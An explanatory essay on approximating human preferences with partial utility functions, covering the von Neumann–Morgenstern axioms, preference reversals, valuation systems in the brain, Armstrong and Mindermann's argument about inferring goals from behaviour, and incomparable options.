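# Approximating human preferences with partial utility functions

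## What a utility function is and what the axioms contribute

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the outcomes a person ranks higher get higher numbers. Economists and philosophers use these functions in decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that most economists before 1900 used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, and explained people's decisions in terms of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should use only comparisons of better and worse. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, then found a way to derive numbers from comparisons, provided that the person compares gambles as well as certain outcomes.

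Their method works for a person whose comparisons satisfy certain conditions, usually stated as four axioms. Real people's comparisons have gaps and sometimes contradict one another. Still, someone choosing between three flats, or deciding whether to hold a party in the garden, often ranks the options consistently enough for a utility function to fit. A partial utility function covers only some outcomes, some respects or some comparisons. How far anyone can rely on it depends on which axiom the person's comparisons violate and what that axiom contributes to the numbers.

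### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

In *Heckerthoughts*, Heckerman (2023) considers a host who must choose between a garden party and an indoor one without knowing the weather. If the weather makes no difference indoors, three outcomes matter: a garden party in sunshine, an indoor party, and a garden party in the rain.

The host's preference relation is written $\succsim$, where $A \succsim B$ means that the host ranks option A at least as high as option B. The host strictly prefers A to B, written $A \succ B$, when $A \succsim B$ holds and $B \succsim A$ does not. The host is indifferent between A and B, written $A \sim B$, when $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim A$ both hold.

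Suppose the host ranks sunshine above indoors and indoors above rain. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduce this ranking, and so do 1000, 1 and 0. Numbers that represent only the order are called ordinal. The host can't choose sunshine, only an indoor party or a gamble on the weather, and the order of the three outcomes doesn't determine which of those is better.

A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Formally, it is a function $p$ that gives every outcome $x$ a probability $p(x) \geq 0$, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. Two lotteries $p$ and $q$ can be mixed into a third, $ap + (1-a)q$, in which the person faces $p$ with probability $a$ and $q$ otherwise. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example with three outcomes, where mixing $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$ with $(0.2, 0.3,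 0.5)$ at weights 0.6 and 0.4 yields $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The first entry is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, and the other two are calculated the same way.

Treating the mixture as just another lottery requires an assumption about the person. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* assumes that the decision maker cares only about consequences and can work out the probabilities when one gamble leads into another. The textbook chapter *Preferences and Utility*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, makes this a separate axiom, nicknamed "no fun in gambling". Someone who enjoys the suspense of a two-stage draw violates it, unless the modeller counts the suspense as part of the outcome.

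The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$U(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,u(x).$$

Expected utility is different from expected money. Most people would take a million dollars over a coin toss for two million or nothing, although both have the same average payout. Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents describes a cautious person who would need more than a 73% chance of a million dollars to give up a certain half million. If receiving nothing has utility 0 and a million dollars has utility 1, then half a million has utility 0.73 for this person. The same chapter describes Chris, who has 29 dollars, badly wants a 30-dollar toy, and would happily bet 9 dollars against 1 on a fair coin. Chris loses 4 dollars on average, but the bet is sensible because the thirtieth dollar buys the toy and the nine at stake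 buy very little. The theory doesn't specify what a person should value or how much.

The axioms justify two claims in the formula that need a defence, both listed in UBC's lecture slides *Utility Theory*. The first is that a single number can represent what a person thinks of an option, and the second is that the right way to combine such numbers with probabilities is to average them.

### The four axioms

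In what follows $p$, $q$ and $r$ stand for any three lotteries over a finite list of outcomes.

Completeness: for any $p$ and $q$,

$$p \succsim q \quad \text{or} \quad q \succsim p.$$

Under the completeness axiom, a person ranks at least one of any two options as high as the other. Ties are allowed, so a host who finds two caterers equally good satisfies the axiom, but a host who has no view on how they compare violates it.

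Transitivity:

$$\text{if } p \succsim q \text{ and } q \succsim r, \text{ then } p \succsim r.$$

If a person ranks the garden at least as high as the living room, and the living room at least as high as the pub, they also rank the garden at least as high as the pub.

Continuity: if $p \succ q \succ r$, then there are probabilities $a$ and $b$, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

$$ap + (1-a)r \;\succ\; q \;\succ\; bp + (1-b)r.$$

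Some mixtures of the best and worst of the three options are better than the middle one, and others are worse. For the host, some chance of sunshine short of certainty is high enough to justify the garden, and some chance above zero is too low. The axiom excludes anyone who would find rain so dreadful that no risk of it is worth taking.

Independence: for any $a$ with $0 < a \leq 1$,

$$ap + (1-a)r \;\succsim\; aq + (1-a)r \iff p \succsim q.$$

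Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking. If a vending machine dispenses water three times in ten whichever button is pressed, a customer who prefers tea to coffee should still press "tea", since water is equally likely either way. Li calls this axiom central to the theory and often the most controversial of the four.

Li encoded the axioms in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, but stated the premise of continuity more loosely than above, as $p \succsim q \succsim r$ with only $p \succ r$ strict. This allows $q$ to be $p$ itself. Continuity then requires some mixture of $p$ with the worse option $r$ to be preferred to $p$, which independence rules out. The axioms as Li prints them can therefore all hold only for a person who is indifferent between everything. The strict version given above, which is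 also one of the versions in MIT OpenCourseWare, avoids this problem. A person still has to check that the axioms are the intended ones, because a proof checker confirms only that the conclusions follow from them.

### The theorem, and where each axiom does its work

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference relation over lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ reproduces it through expected utility:

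$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \;\geq\; \sum_x q(x)\,u(x).$$

They also proved that the function is unique up to positive linear rescaling, meaning that two functions $u$ and $v$ reproduce the same relation exactly when $v = cu + d$ for some number $d$ and positive number $c$.

Peterson, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, separately proves the "only if" half of the theorem, that anyone with such a utility function satisfies all four axioms. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, a machine-checked treatment, also describe the conditions as necessary and sufficient. So if a person breaks even one axiom, no single function can reproduce all of that person's comparisons by averaging. Anyone modeling such a person with utility functions has to cover fewer options, use several functions at once, or accept some errors.

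The proof builds a ladder and finds a rung on it for every option. The version in MIT OpenCourseWare runs roughly as follows.

By completeness, every pair of outcomes has a ranking, and by transitivity, the rankings never run in a circle, so a finite list of outcomes has a best member $b$ and a worst member $w$. If the person is indifferent between $b$ and $w$, they are indifferent between everything, and a function that gives every outcome 0 represents their preferences. Otherwise, let rung $t$ of the ladder be the lottery that yields $b$ with probability $t$ and $w$ with probability $1-t$, so that rung 0 is $w$ for certain and rung 1 is $b$ for certain.

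Showing that higher rungs are better requires independence. For example, rungs 0.7 and 0.5 both contain a 50% chance of $b$ and a 30% chance of $w$. They differ only in the remaining 20%, which goes to $b$ on the higher rung and to $w$ on the lower. Since $b$ is better than $w$, independence implies that the higher rung is better.

Now take some outcome $x$ between best and worst. The person ranks $x$ above the bottom rung and below the top one, so the preference has to switch somewhere on the way up, and by testing the midpoint and halving the gap again and again one can close in on the place. As Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents proves, the switching point exists even without continuity. What continuity adds is that the person is indifferent at that point. Without it there might be someone who turns down every rung except the very top, where $b$ is certain. The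 switching point would then be 1, but giving $x$ the utility 1 would put it level with $b$, which this person ranks strictly higher. With continuity each outcome has a rung that exactly matches it, and the height of the rung is its utility:

$$x \sim u(x)\,b + (1 - u(x))\,w.$$

The independence axiom extends utility from outcomes to lotteries. If we replace each outcome $x$ of a lottery $p$ with the lottery between $b$ and $w$ that the person likes equally well, which gives $b$ with probability $u(x)$, then by independence each replacement leaves the person indifferent. After the last replacement, only $b$ and $w$ remain, and the total probability of $b$ is $\sum_x p(x)\,u(x)$, which is the expected utility of $p$. The person therefore prefers whichever of two lotteries has the higher expected utility.

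MIT OpenCourseWare also has a geometric version, which helps show what still holds without independence. Lotteries over three outcomes fill a triangle, with a sure outcome at each corner. Completeness, transitivity and a slightly stronger form of continuity are enough to give every point a number that reproduces the person's ranking. The lines that join equally good lotteries may still bend, and independence is what makes them straight and parallel. A person who violates only independence therefore still has a numerical scale for lotteries, but averaging the values of the three corners doesn't give a lottery's place on it.

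### Reading off a utility from one person's answers

The proof also provides a method for finding the host's utilities by interview. The interviewer assigns a utility of 1 to the sunny garden party, the host's best outcome, and 0 to the rained-out one. The interviewer then looks for the chance of sunshine at which the host has no preference between the garden and the living room.

Suppose the host would hold the party indoors if the chance of sun were 50% or 70%, but in the garden if it were 90%. At 80%, the host would be equally content with either, so the indoor party has a utility of 0.8.

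Suppose the forecast gives a 70% chance of sun. The garden has an expected utility of $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$ and the living room has 0.8, so the host should move the party indoors. Heckerman's example has the same two totals. The utility of 0.8 also settles comparisons the host was never asked to make. A coin toss between an indoor party and a rained-out one has an expected utility of 0.4, so the host should be indifferent between that coin toss and a garden party with a 40% chance of sun. If the host disagrees, either their preferences violate an axiom or one of their earlier answers was inaccurate.

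The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Multiplying the three utilities by 10 and subtracting 5 gives 5, 3 and −5. At a 70% chance of sun, the garden now scores 2 and the living room 3, so the decision is the same. Squaring the original utilities gives 1, 0.64 and 0, which keeps their order but changes the decision, because the garden now scores 0.7 and the living room 0.64. (MIT OpenCourseWare makes the point with square roots.) Changing the zero or the unit also preserves the ratios between differences, so the step from rain to indoors is always four times the step from indoors to sunshine. But calling the indoor party "80% as good" as the sunny one is meaningless, because a different zero would give a different percentage. The factor of four reflects how much risk of rain the host will accept for a chance at sunshine, not how much pleasure the host gets from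 each outcome.

Few hosts could tell a probability of 0.80 from 0.79. Heckerman concedes that nobody can state the matching probability with infinite precision, and recommends sensitivity analysis, which means checking whether the decision would change if the number were slightly different. If the chance of sun is 70%, the decision stays the same as long as the host's true point of indifference is above 70%.

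### Three ways for a utility function to be partial

The host's utility function is partial because it covers only three outcomes. It can be extended to a new outcome without changing the existing utilities, as long as the axioms hold for that outcome too. If the host would like a weekend by the sea even more than a sunny garden party, the interviewer can ask what chance of the weekend, with a rained-out party as the alternative, would be as good as the sunny party for certain. If the answer is 50%, the weekend gets a utility of $1/0.5 = 2$.

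A function can also score every option, but in only one respect. Someone looking for a flat might score every flat in town by the length of the commute and leave rent, noise and light for later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a building design, with separate rankings for cost, sustainability, aesthetics and fire safety. In one approach it describes, each of these has its own "partial utility function". The commute scores are no guide to which flat to rent until the person has decided something about how to weigh commuting time against rent.

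The remaining sense involves several functions. Suppose the host, when pressed, will say only that the point of indifference lies between 75% and 85%. Each number in that range gives a utility function, and all of them fit the host's answers equally well. One can keep the whole set and count an option as better only if none of the functions ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. With a 70% chance of sun, every function in the set ranks the living room higher, and with 90%, every function ranks the garden higher. With 80%, the functions disagree, so the pair is left unranked. Picking a single function would settle the 80% case, but the result would depend on which function was picked, not on anything the host said. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under fairly wide conditions, one can recover an incomplete preference relation from the set of all utility functions compatible with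 it.

These senses can combine. The flat-hunter may have scores for the journey only, only for the flats on one website, and only to within a range. The senses are still worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. If outcomes are missing, we need to ask more questions. If a respect is missing, we need a way to weigh one thing against another. If a pair is unranked, the person may have no view about it, and further questions might then produce an answer without uncovering a preference that was there before.

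### The axioms as description, as advice and as a modelling convenience

People who write about the axioms do different things with them, and evidence against an axiom counts differently in each case.

Read as description, the axioms are claims about how people choose. A decision maker who follows them "acts as if" maximizing expected utility, in MIT OpenCourseWare's phrase, but need not work out any averages mentally. These claims can be false, and Heckerman takes it as well known that people often do not follow the axioms in real decisions.

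Heckerman nonetheless recommends the axioms as properties that a decision maker should have, which is the normative reading. In *Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson treat normative theory of this kind as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. A survey that finds people breaking an axiom does not refute the normative reading, which concerns how people should choose. But each axiom needs its own argument, and the arguments vary in strength. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defends completeness on the ground that an agent has to act, and that by acting it at least implicitly prefers one outcome to another. This inference seems hasty, because a person who settles a hard choice by tossing a coin has acted, but the toss is poor evidence that the person ranked the chosen option higher.

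On the third reading, the axioms only have to be useful simplifications. Li grants that people sometimes find options hard to compare, but keeps completeness because it simplifies modelling. On this view, a function built on the axioms is adequate if it gets enough of a person's choices right for the purpose at hand. A function that is good enough for planning parties might be much too crude for choosing a medical treatment.

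Suppose the host, who would stay indoors at a 70% chance of sun, chose the garden last month at a 65% chance, with everything else the same. No utility function that ranks sunshine above rain can reproduce both choices, because together with transitivity they would make the garden at a 65% chance of sun better than the garden at 70%. Expected utility theory is therefore false as a description of this host. It can still be used as advice, and it then gives the host a reason to take back one of the two choices, but no reason to take back one rather than the other. Someone who only wants a workable model would probably keep the original indifference point of 80% and note the choice it gets wrong, since it fits the other choice and everything else the host has said. An indifference point between 65% and 70% would get both choices wrong.

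## How people decide, and what a utility function could be fitted to

The interview that gave the host a utility of 0.8 for an indoor party works best if the host already had a point of indifference for the questions to reveal. Psychologists have found that people often form a preference while answering, and that how they are asked affects which preference they form. Anyone fitting a utility function to a person therefore has to decide what to fit it to. It could be the person's choices, the prices they name, some process in the brain, or the comparisons they make in their head.

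### Preferences that people construct while answering

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used two methods to test which of two gambles people preferred. One gamble offered a high chance of a modest prize, and the other a low chance of a large one. Many people picked the safer gamble when choosing between them but named a higher price for the riskier one when valuing each separately, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal.

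Suppose someone chooses gamble A, a 90% chance of 10 dollars, over gamble B, a 10% chance of 90 dollars. Asked what sum would be exactly as good as each gamble, the same person says 8 dollars for A and 12 for B. Taken together, the answers run in a circle:

$$B \sim 12 \text{ dollars} \succ 8 \text{ dollars} \sim A \succ B.$$

A utility function fitted to the choice ranks A higher, and one fitted to the prices ranks B higher. No function can reproduce both.

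A common explanation is that people who have to name a price start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the chance of not getting it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, likewise attribute the reversal to people using different mental operations to choose and to price. They add that neither method is obviously biased, so it is hard to tell which would reveal the person's true preference.

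The same thing happens with coffee mugs, which are more familiar than gambles. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler randomly assigned students to different groups. Students in one group said, for each of a range of sums, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Students in another group were given a mug first and then said at which of the same sums they would sell it back. Both groups ended up with either a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Being given the mug first seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

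Read and van Leeuwen found a similar effect of hunger. They asked workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Whatever time of day the snack would arrive, workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they made the choice in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier.

Some preferences are more stable than this. A household comparing energy suppliers that sell the same product presumably wants to pay less, even if complicated tariffs lead it to choose a more expensive one. An observer can call that choice a mistake because the suppliers can be ranked by their final bills, regardless of how the household sees them. Infante and colleagues point out that apples and chocolate bars have no such ranking.

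### How a choice builds up

Psychologists often model a quick decision as evidence that accumulates until it reaches a threshold. In a simple version, a diner deciding between cake and fruit keeps a mental tally that starts at zero. Thoughts in favour of cake push the tally up, thoughts in favour of fruit push it down, and random variation moves it either way. The diner takes the cake if the tally reaches 3 and the fruit if it reaches −3. A more careful diner has thresholds further from zero and so takes longer to decide. Close calls also take longer, and people answer them less consistently.

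In some versions attention matters too. Let $w$ be the share of attention that goes to the cake, and let the pull of each option be a number. The average step is then

$$w \times \text{pull of cake} - (1-w) \times \text{pull of fruit}.$$

Suppose the cake has a pull of 5 and the fruit a pull of 6. If the diner divides attention evenly, the average step is $2.5 - 3 = -0.5$, and the diner tends to reach the threshold for fruit after about six steps. If the pulls stay the same but the cake stands at the front of the counter and gets 60% of the attention, the average step is $3 - 2.4 = 0.6$, and the diner tends to reach the threshold for cake after about five steps.

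One could fit the utility function to the pulls and treat attention as interference. The fruit would then get the higher utility, on the assumption that evenly divided attention shows what the diner really wants. Infante and colleagues object that treating one division of attention as "correct" doesn't help explain why people's choices follow the display. To explain that, it is enough to describe how the display directs attention and how attention affects the weight of each consideration. Using evenly divided attention as the standard may still be sensible, but the modeller has to defend it on other grounds.

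### Habits, reflexes and plans

People don't weigh up every choice like this. *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (Muehlhauser, 2012) uses a chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan to describe three systems that value options and all contribute to choice. In planning, or model-based valuation, an animal uses what it has learned about the world to predict where each action would lead and how good the result would be. In habit, or model-free valuation, it relies on how well each action has turned out before. In reflex, or Pavlovian valuation, it automatically approaches attractive things and withdraws from unpleasant ones.

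Planning, habit and reflex can favor different actions. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese, and an experimenter then poisons the cheese. A rat that plans will stop pressing if it knows about the poison, but a rat acting on habit will continue because it has stored the value of pressing, not what pressing delivers. An observer who fitted a utility function to the habitual rat's lever presses would conclude that it wants poisoned cheese. Reflexes can be just as counterproductive. When an experimenter made food recede as animals approached and come nearer as they retreated, the animals still approached.

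Muehlhauser suggested that people violate the axioms because the three systems conflict, and that planning alone might involve something like a utility function. On reflection, people might accept the planning system's valuations as their own and reject the other two systems as approximations that take less computation. He was interested in this because of coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. That would be much easier to work out if the brain already contained a utility function. Muehlhauser cautioned that nobody yet knew how the three systems combine to produce a choice, or whether planning really uses a coherent utility function. He also reported Yudkowsky's worry that love and friendship might belong to the two systems people had rejected.

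The poisoned cheese example makes the suggestion attractive, since a habit that outlives its purpose is a poor guide to what anyone wants. But planning requires goals. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Dayan observes that the three systems could produce quite different choices even if they shared one utility function for outcomes. Planning is then the most accurate way to pursue the utilities, but where they come from is a separate question, which one reader of the post raised about the planning system's final goals. If a person's goals come partly from bodily reactions and long-standing attachments, discarding reflex and habit might discard the goals as well.

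There is some evidence that the brain values options in more than one way at once. *Separate encoding of model-based and model-free valuations in the human brain* reports two concurrent value signals in the human prefrontal cortex, one matching each kind of learning. This does not show that the planning valuation is coherent. Other researchers warn against matching the two kinds of learning too confidently to two separate faculties. Infante and colleagues raise a further doubt about the related idea of a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2. Reflection evolved later, as an addition to automatic processes that already produced workable behaviour, so its main job may be to help with difficult cases, and there is no obvious reason why it should be able to rank everything by itself.

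### Whether the brain computes value at all

Muehlhauser's post assumes that groups of neurons encode how much the chooser values each option, and that the chooser then takes the option with the highest value or one whose value is high enough. The best-known evidence for this comes from a 2006 study in which Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys choices between different amounts of two juices. They used the choices to work out an exchange rate between the juices, such as one drop of the first for three drops of the second. They found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, whose firing rates varied with the value calculated from that exchange rate. Some neurons responded to the value of one of the juices on offer, and others to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose.

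Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain need not compute value as a single number on a scale common to all options. Experimenters estimate value from choices, and many other things vary with it, including how much attention an animal pays to an offer. A neuron that responds to one of these would look like a neuron that encodes value. Animals can also choose well without such a number, by learning to repeat what went well in a given situation or by following a simple rule, such as comparing options on one attribute at a time.

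Both accounts are compatible with monkeys trading juices at a steady rate, so a utility function could reproduce those choices either way. The dispute matters more for comparisons nobody has observed. If the monkey's brain puts every option on one scale, utilities estimated from some pairs of juices should carry over to new pairs. If the monkey has only learned what to do in familiar situations, the function may fail outside them.

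Even if there is a value signal to record, a utility function fitted to it would describe a monkey only in a particular condition. Juice is worth more to a thirsty monkey than to one that has just drunk its fill. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, treat this dependence of value on context as an open problem and discuss theories in which animals keep track of their current and desired internal states.

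### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal

So far the difficulty has been that people behave inconsistently. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that even an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation would have a problem inferring that person's preferences. The paper is about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any observer.

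It starts from the premise that behaviour results from applying a planning procedure to a goal. The goal is a reward function $R$, which scores actions in each situation and plays the part of a utility function. The planner $p$ is everything that leads from the goal to behaviour, including the person's intelligence, biases and mistakes. The resulting behaviour is a policy $\pi$, a complete list of what the person would do in each situation. In symbols,

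$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The observer knows $\pi$ and wants to find $R$.

The next premise is that many pairs of planner and goal produce the same policy. In the party example, the host's utilities are 1 for a sunny garden party, 0.8 for an indoor party and 0 for a rained-out garden party. A rational host picks the option with the higher expected utility. An anti-rational host with the opposite utilities, −1, −0.8 and 0, always picks the option with the lower expected utility, and so makes the same choices.

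| Chance of sun | Rational host | Anti-rational host with the opposite goal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Garden 0.9, indoors 0.8: picks the garden | Garden −0.9, indoors −0.8: picks the garden |
| 70% | Garden 0.7, indoors 0.8: picks indoors | Garden −0.7, indoors −0.8: picks indoors |

The hosts also agree at every other forecast, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem avoids this ambiguity by assuming that people choose what they rank higher, so we can multiply a utility function only by a positive number.

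Any goal, not just an opposite one, fits any policy given a suitable planner, because the planner can produce that policy regardless of the goal. A third host might have no goal and follow the rule "garden if the chance of sun is above 80%". Watching for longer doesn't help, since the observer already knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever a helper does on the basis of a guess about the goal, some goal that fits the evidence makes the resulting loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

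Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to infer a person's goal, even though an anti-rational host may seem needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of a planner and goal together by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. Running the planner on the goal reproduces the policy, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a planner that ignores its goal and outputs the policy, combined with a goal that scores everything 0, is hardly more complicated than the policy, so it is among the simplest explanations available. Another is a planner that takes whatever action scores highest at that moment, combined with a goal that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which implies that the person never makes a mistake.

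The anti-rational explanation isn't among the very simplest, but it is about as simple as the sensible one, because the two differ by only two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goal from its exact opposite.

The results depend on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character long, so the claim covers only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. Counting running time as well as length makes little difference. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, as a conjecture, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty ones, because a realistic planner has to contain a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the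 effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the buyers would have to include the size of the effect for each product. If the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation is about as simple as the empty ones, and simplicity still gives no reason to choose it over them or over the anti-rational one.

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Nobody seriously suspects the party host of being anti-rational, for example. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour, which the two call normative assumptions. To infer the host's preferences, it is enough to assume that people who know the forecast and are in no hurry usually pick what they prefer. In the coffee mug case, the choosers and the sellers both seem informed and unhurried, so we would need a further assumption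 to say which group was in error.

### Looking inside the head

One way to address this problem is to use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win Bob's money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites. If we could see that Alice estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were good, we would conclude that she wanted the money. If she estimated them from Bob's confident manner and called because she expected to lose, we would conclude that she wanted to flatter him. Normally we would look at what she does on other occasions, such as when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting those occasions also requires normative assumptions.

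Armstrong later proposed a definition of preference along these lines. His "partial preference" is a comparison that a person makes in a mental model between two situations that differ in only one respect. Examples are wishing to be rich instead of poor, or not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. This definition separates the two hosts, because the rational host imagines a sunny garden party and likes the idea, while the anti-rational host imagines the same party, dislikes it and holds it anyway.

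Armstrong (2019), in *Toy model piece #4*, states the definition formally. Let $S$ be a set of possible worlds, and let $l$ be a rule that takes each world $s$ in $S$ to a counterpart $l(s)$ which differs in the feature that matters, with no two worlds sharing a counterpart. The partial preference is then

$$s \succ l(s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } S.$$

If someone prefers a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin, $l$ replaces the ice cream with the kick. If someone thinks that more people are better than fewer, $l$ removes one person. Applying this second $l$ repeatedly produces a chain of worlds from the most populous to the empty one, with utility falling at each step.

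An earlier version of the definition split every world into a feature that varies and a fixed background. This works for the ice cream example but not for population, because the range of possible populations depends on the background: a galactic civilisation can hold a trillion people, but an idyllic village can't. The new version gives utility differences only within a chain, so it still doesn't rank a village against a galactic civilisation if they lie on different chains. Armstrong needs a separate procedure to combine partial preferences into one utility function.

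He acknowledges that treating these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption, which people choose to make and no fact about the brain forces on them. The approach also requires a way to tell what a person's mental states are about. We can read Alice's mind only if we know which of her brain states stand for cards and which for Bob. Armstrong suggests finding out which features of the outside world each internal state helps to predict.

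Preference reversal causes a different problem. Armstrong knows that a question can create a preference that wasn't there before, so he would rely on short hypothetical questions that disturb a person's thinking as little as possible. But "Which gamble would you take?" and "What is this gamble worth to you?" both fit that description, and they can rank the same gambles differently. He would probably have to record both comparisons and weight them to resolve the conflict. That seems better than ignoring one, though the ranking then depends on how he sets the weights.

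### The objection that there is no rational agent inside

Many economists treat inconsistencies in a person's choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them, a method known as preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's standard is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. Nobody has explained the psychology of this inner agent or shown that it has consistent preferences.

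"Preference purification and the inner rational agent" describes Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. It compares him with SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory and complete information. SuperReasoner knows precisely how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't determine which is better overall, his intelligence can't settle the question, and he still feels drawn to whichever is in front. He breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. His choice may therefore depend on the display just as Joe's does, so removing Joe's errors needn't reveal a stable preference.

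If a rational person must rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would make little sense to say that Joe had that ranking all along.

In *On the Econ within*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2016) questions whether purified preferences really lack a psychological basis. He describes a version of Joe who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. It seems fair to say that this Joe would prefer fruit if he were thinking straight, and we can base that claim on ordinary facts about him without assuming an inner agent. Infante and colleagues answer that Joe also values small pleasures and a bit of spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking Joe which mood represents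 his true self may not help, since his answer could depend on where he is when we ask.

Hausman's case looks strongest when a person's regrets are consistent. If a smoker wants to quit whether he is waking up, at work or holding a cigarette, we have good grounds for calling his next cigarette a mistake. Those grounds weaken the more his judgment changes with the setting.

Another defence defines purified preferences without appealing to an inner process, as the preferences a person would have if their attitudes met certain standards of consistency, such as transitivity. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but consistency alone seldom determines a single set of preferences. A student would be consistent whether they valued the mug at $3.12 in both situations or at $7.12 in both.

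The objection applies only in part to Armstrong. He starts from contradictory partial preferences and doesn't assume that people are consistent underneath. But he would discount some of these preferences as biases or because they rest on false beliefs. To identify the biases, at least, he needs a standard of error that the comparisons themselves may not provide. The objection also goes further than the result he proved with Mindermann. They show that we can't infer a person's true goal from behaviour, whereas Infante and colleagues doubt that a person always has one.

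Infante and colleagues accept fitting consistent functions to inconsistent people, but they recommend thinking of it as regularisation, which means tidying data so that a model can use them. For example, an economist who maps unemployment has to give each job seeker one home address, although some have two and some have none. The choice of address is partly arbitrary, but it does no harm as long as nobody treats it as evidence of where people really live.

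They apply the same idea to a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctor can reasonably fit a utility function to those answers and act on it. But if the patient wakes up and disagrees, the doctor can't reply that the function shows what the patient wanted all along.

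## Completeness and options that cannot be ranked

A fitted utility function ranks every pair of options it covers, because it assigns each option a number and any two numbers can be compared. A doctor who fits one to an unconscious patient's old survey answers gets a ranking for every pair of treatments, even pairs on which the patient had no view. The completeness axiom assumes that no such pairs exist, and economists have doubted it from the start. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, recall that von Neumann and Morgenstern found it "very dubious" whether the axiom was even a convenient idealisation. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, thought several of the axioms were inaccurate descriptions of real life, but found completeness in particular "hard to accept even from the normative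 viewpoint".

Suppose someone has viewed two flats and, when asked which is better, names neither. They may be indifferent, finding the flats equally good. They may be undecided, and have a favourite by the next morning. They may have a ranking they don't know about, which a month in each flat would reveal. Or the flats may be incomparable for them, so that no amount of thought or information would produce a ranking.

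Completeness allows a person to be indifferent between two options. It also holds when an interviewer can't discover the person's ranking, because the ranking still exists. Indecision violates the axiom until the person decides, while incomparability violates it permanently. The modeller should give the same number to options the person is indifferent between, collect more evidence when a ranking exists but is unknown, wait when the person is undecided, and leave incomparable options unranked against each other.

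### The small-improvement test

An interviewer can tell indifference from the other three by making one option slightly better. Suppose the landlord of the first flat cuts the rent by 10 euros a month. An indifferent flat-hunter would now prefer the first flat, so one who is glad of the cut but still can't choose wasn't indifferent.

In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh traces this reasoning to Ronald de Sousa, who in 1974 imagined a woman struggling to choose between her virtue and \$1,000, and finding the choice no easier when the offer rises to \$1,500. Ruth Chang's better-known case compares a career in law with one in philosophy, described so that neither is better. Adding \$1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career, but doesn't seem to make it better than the career in philosophy.

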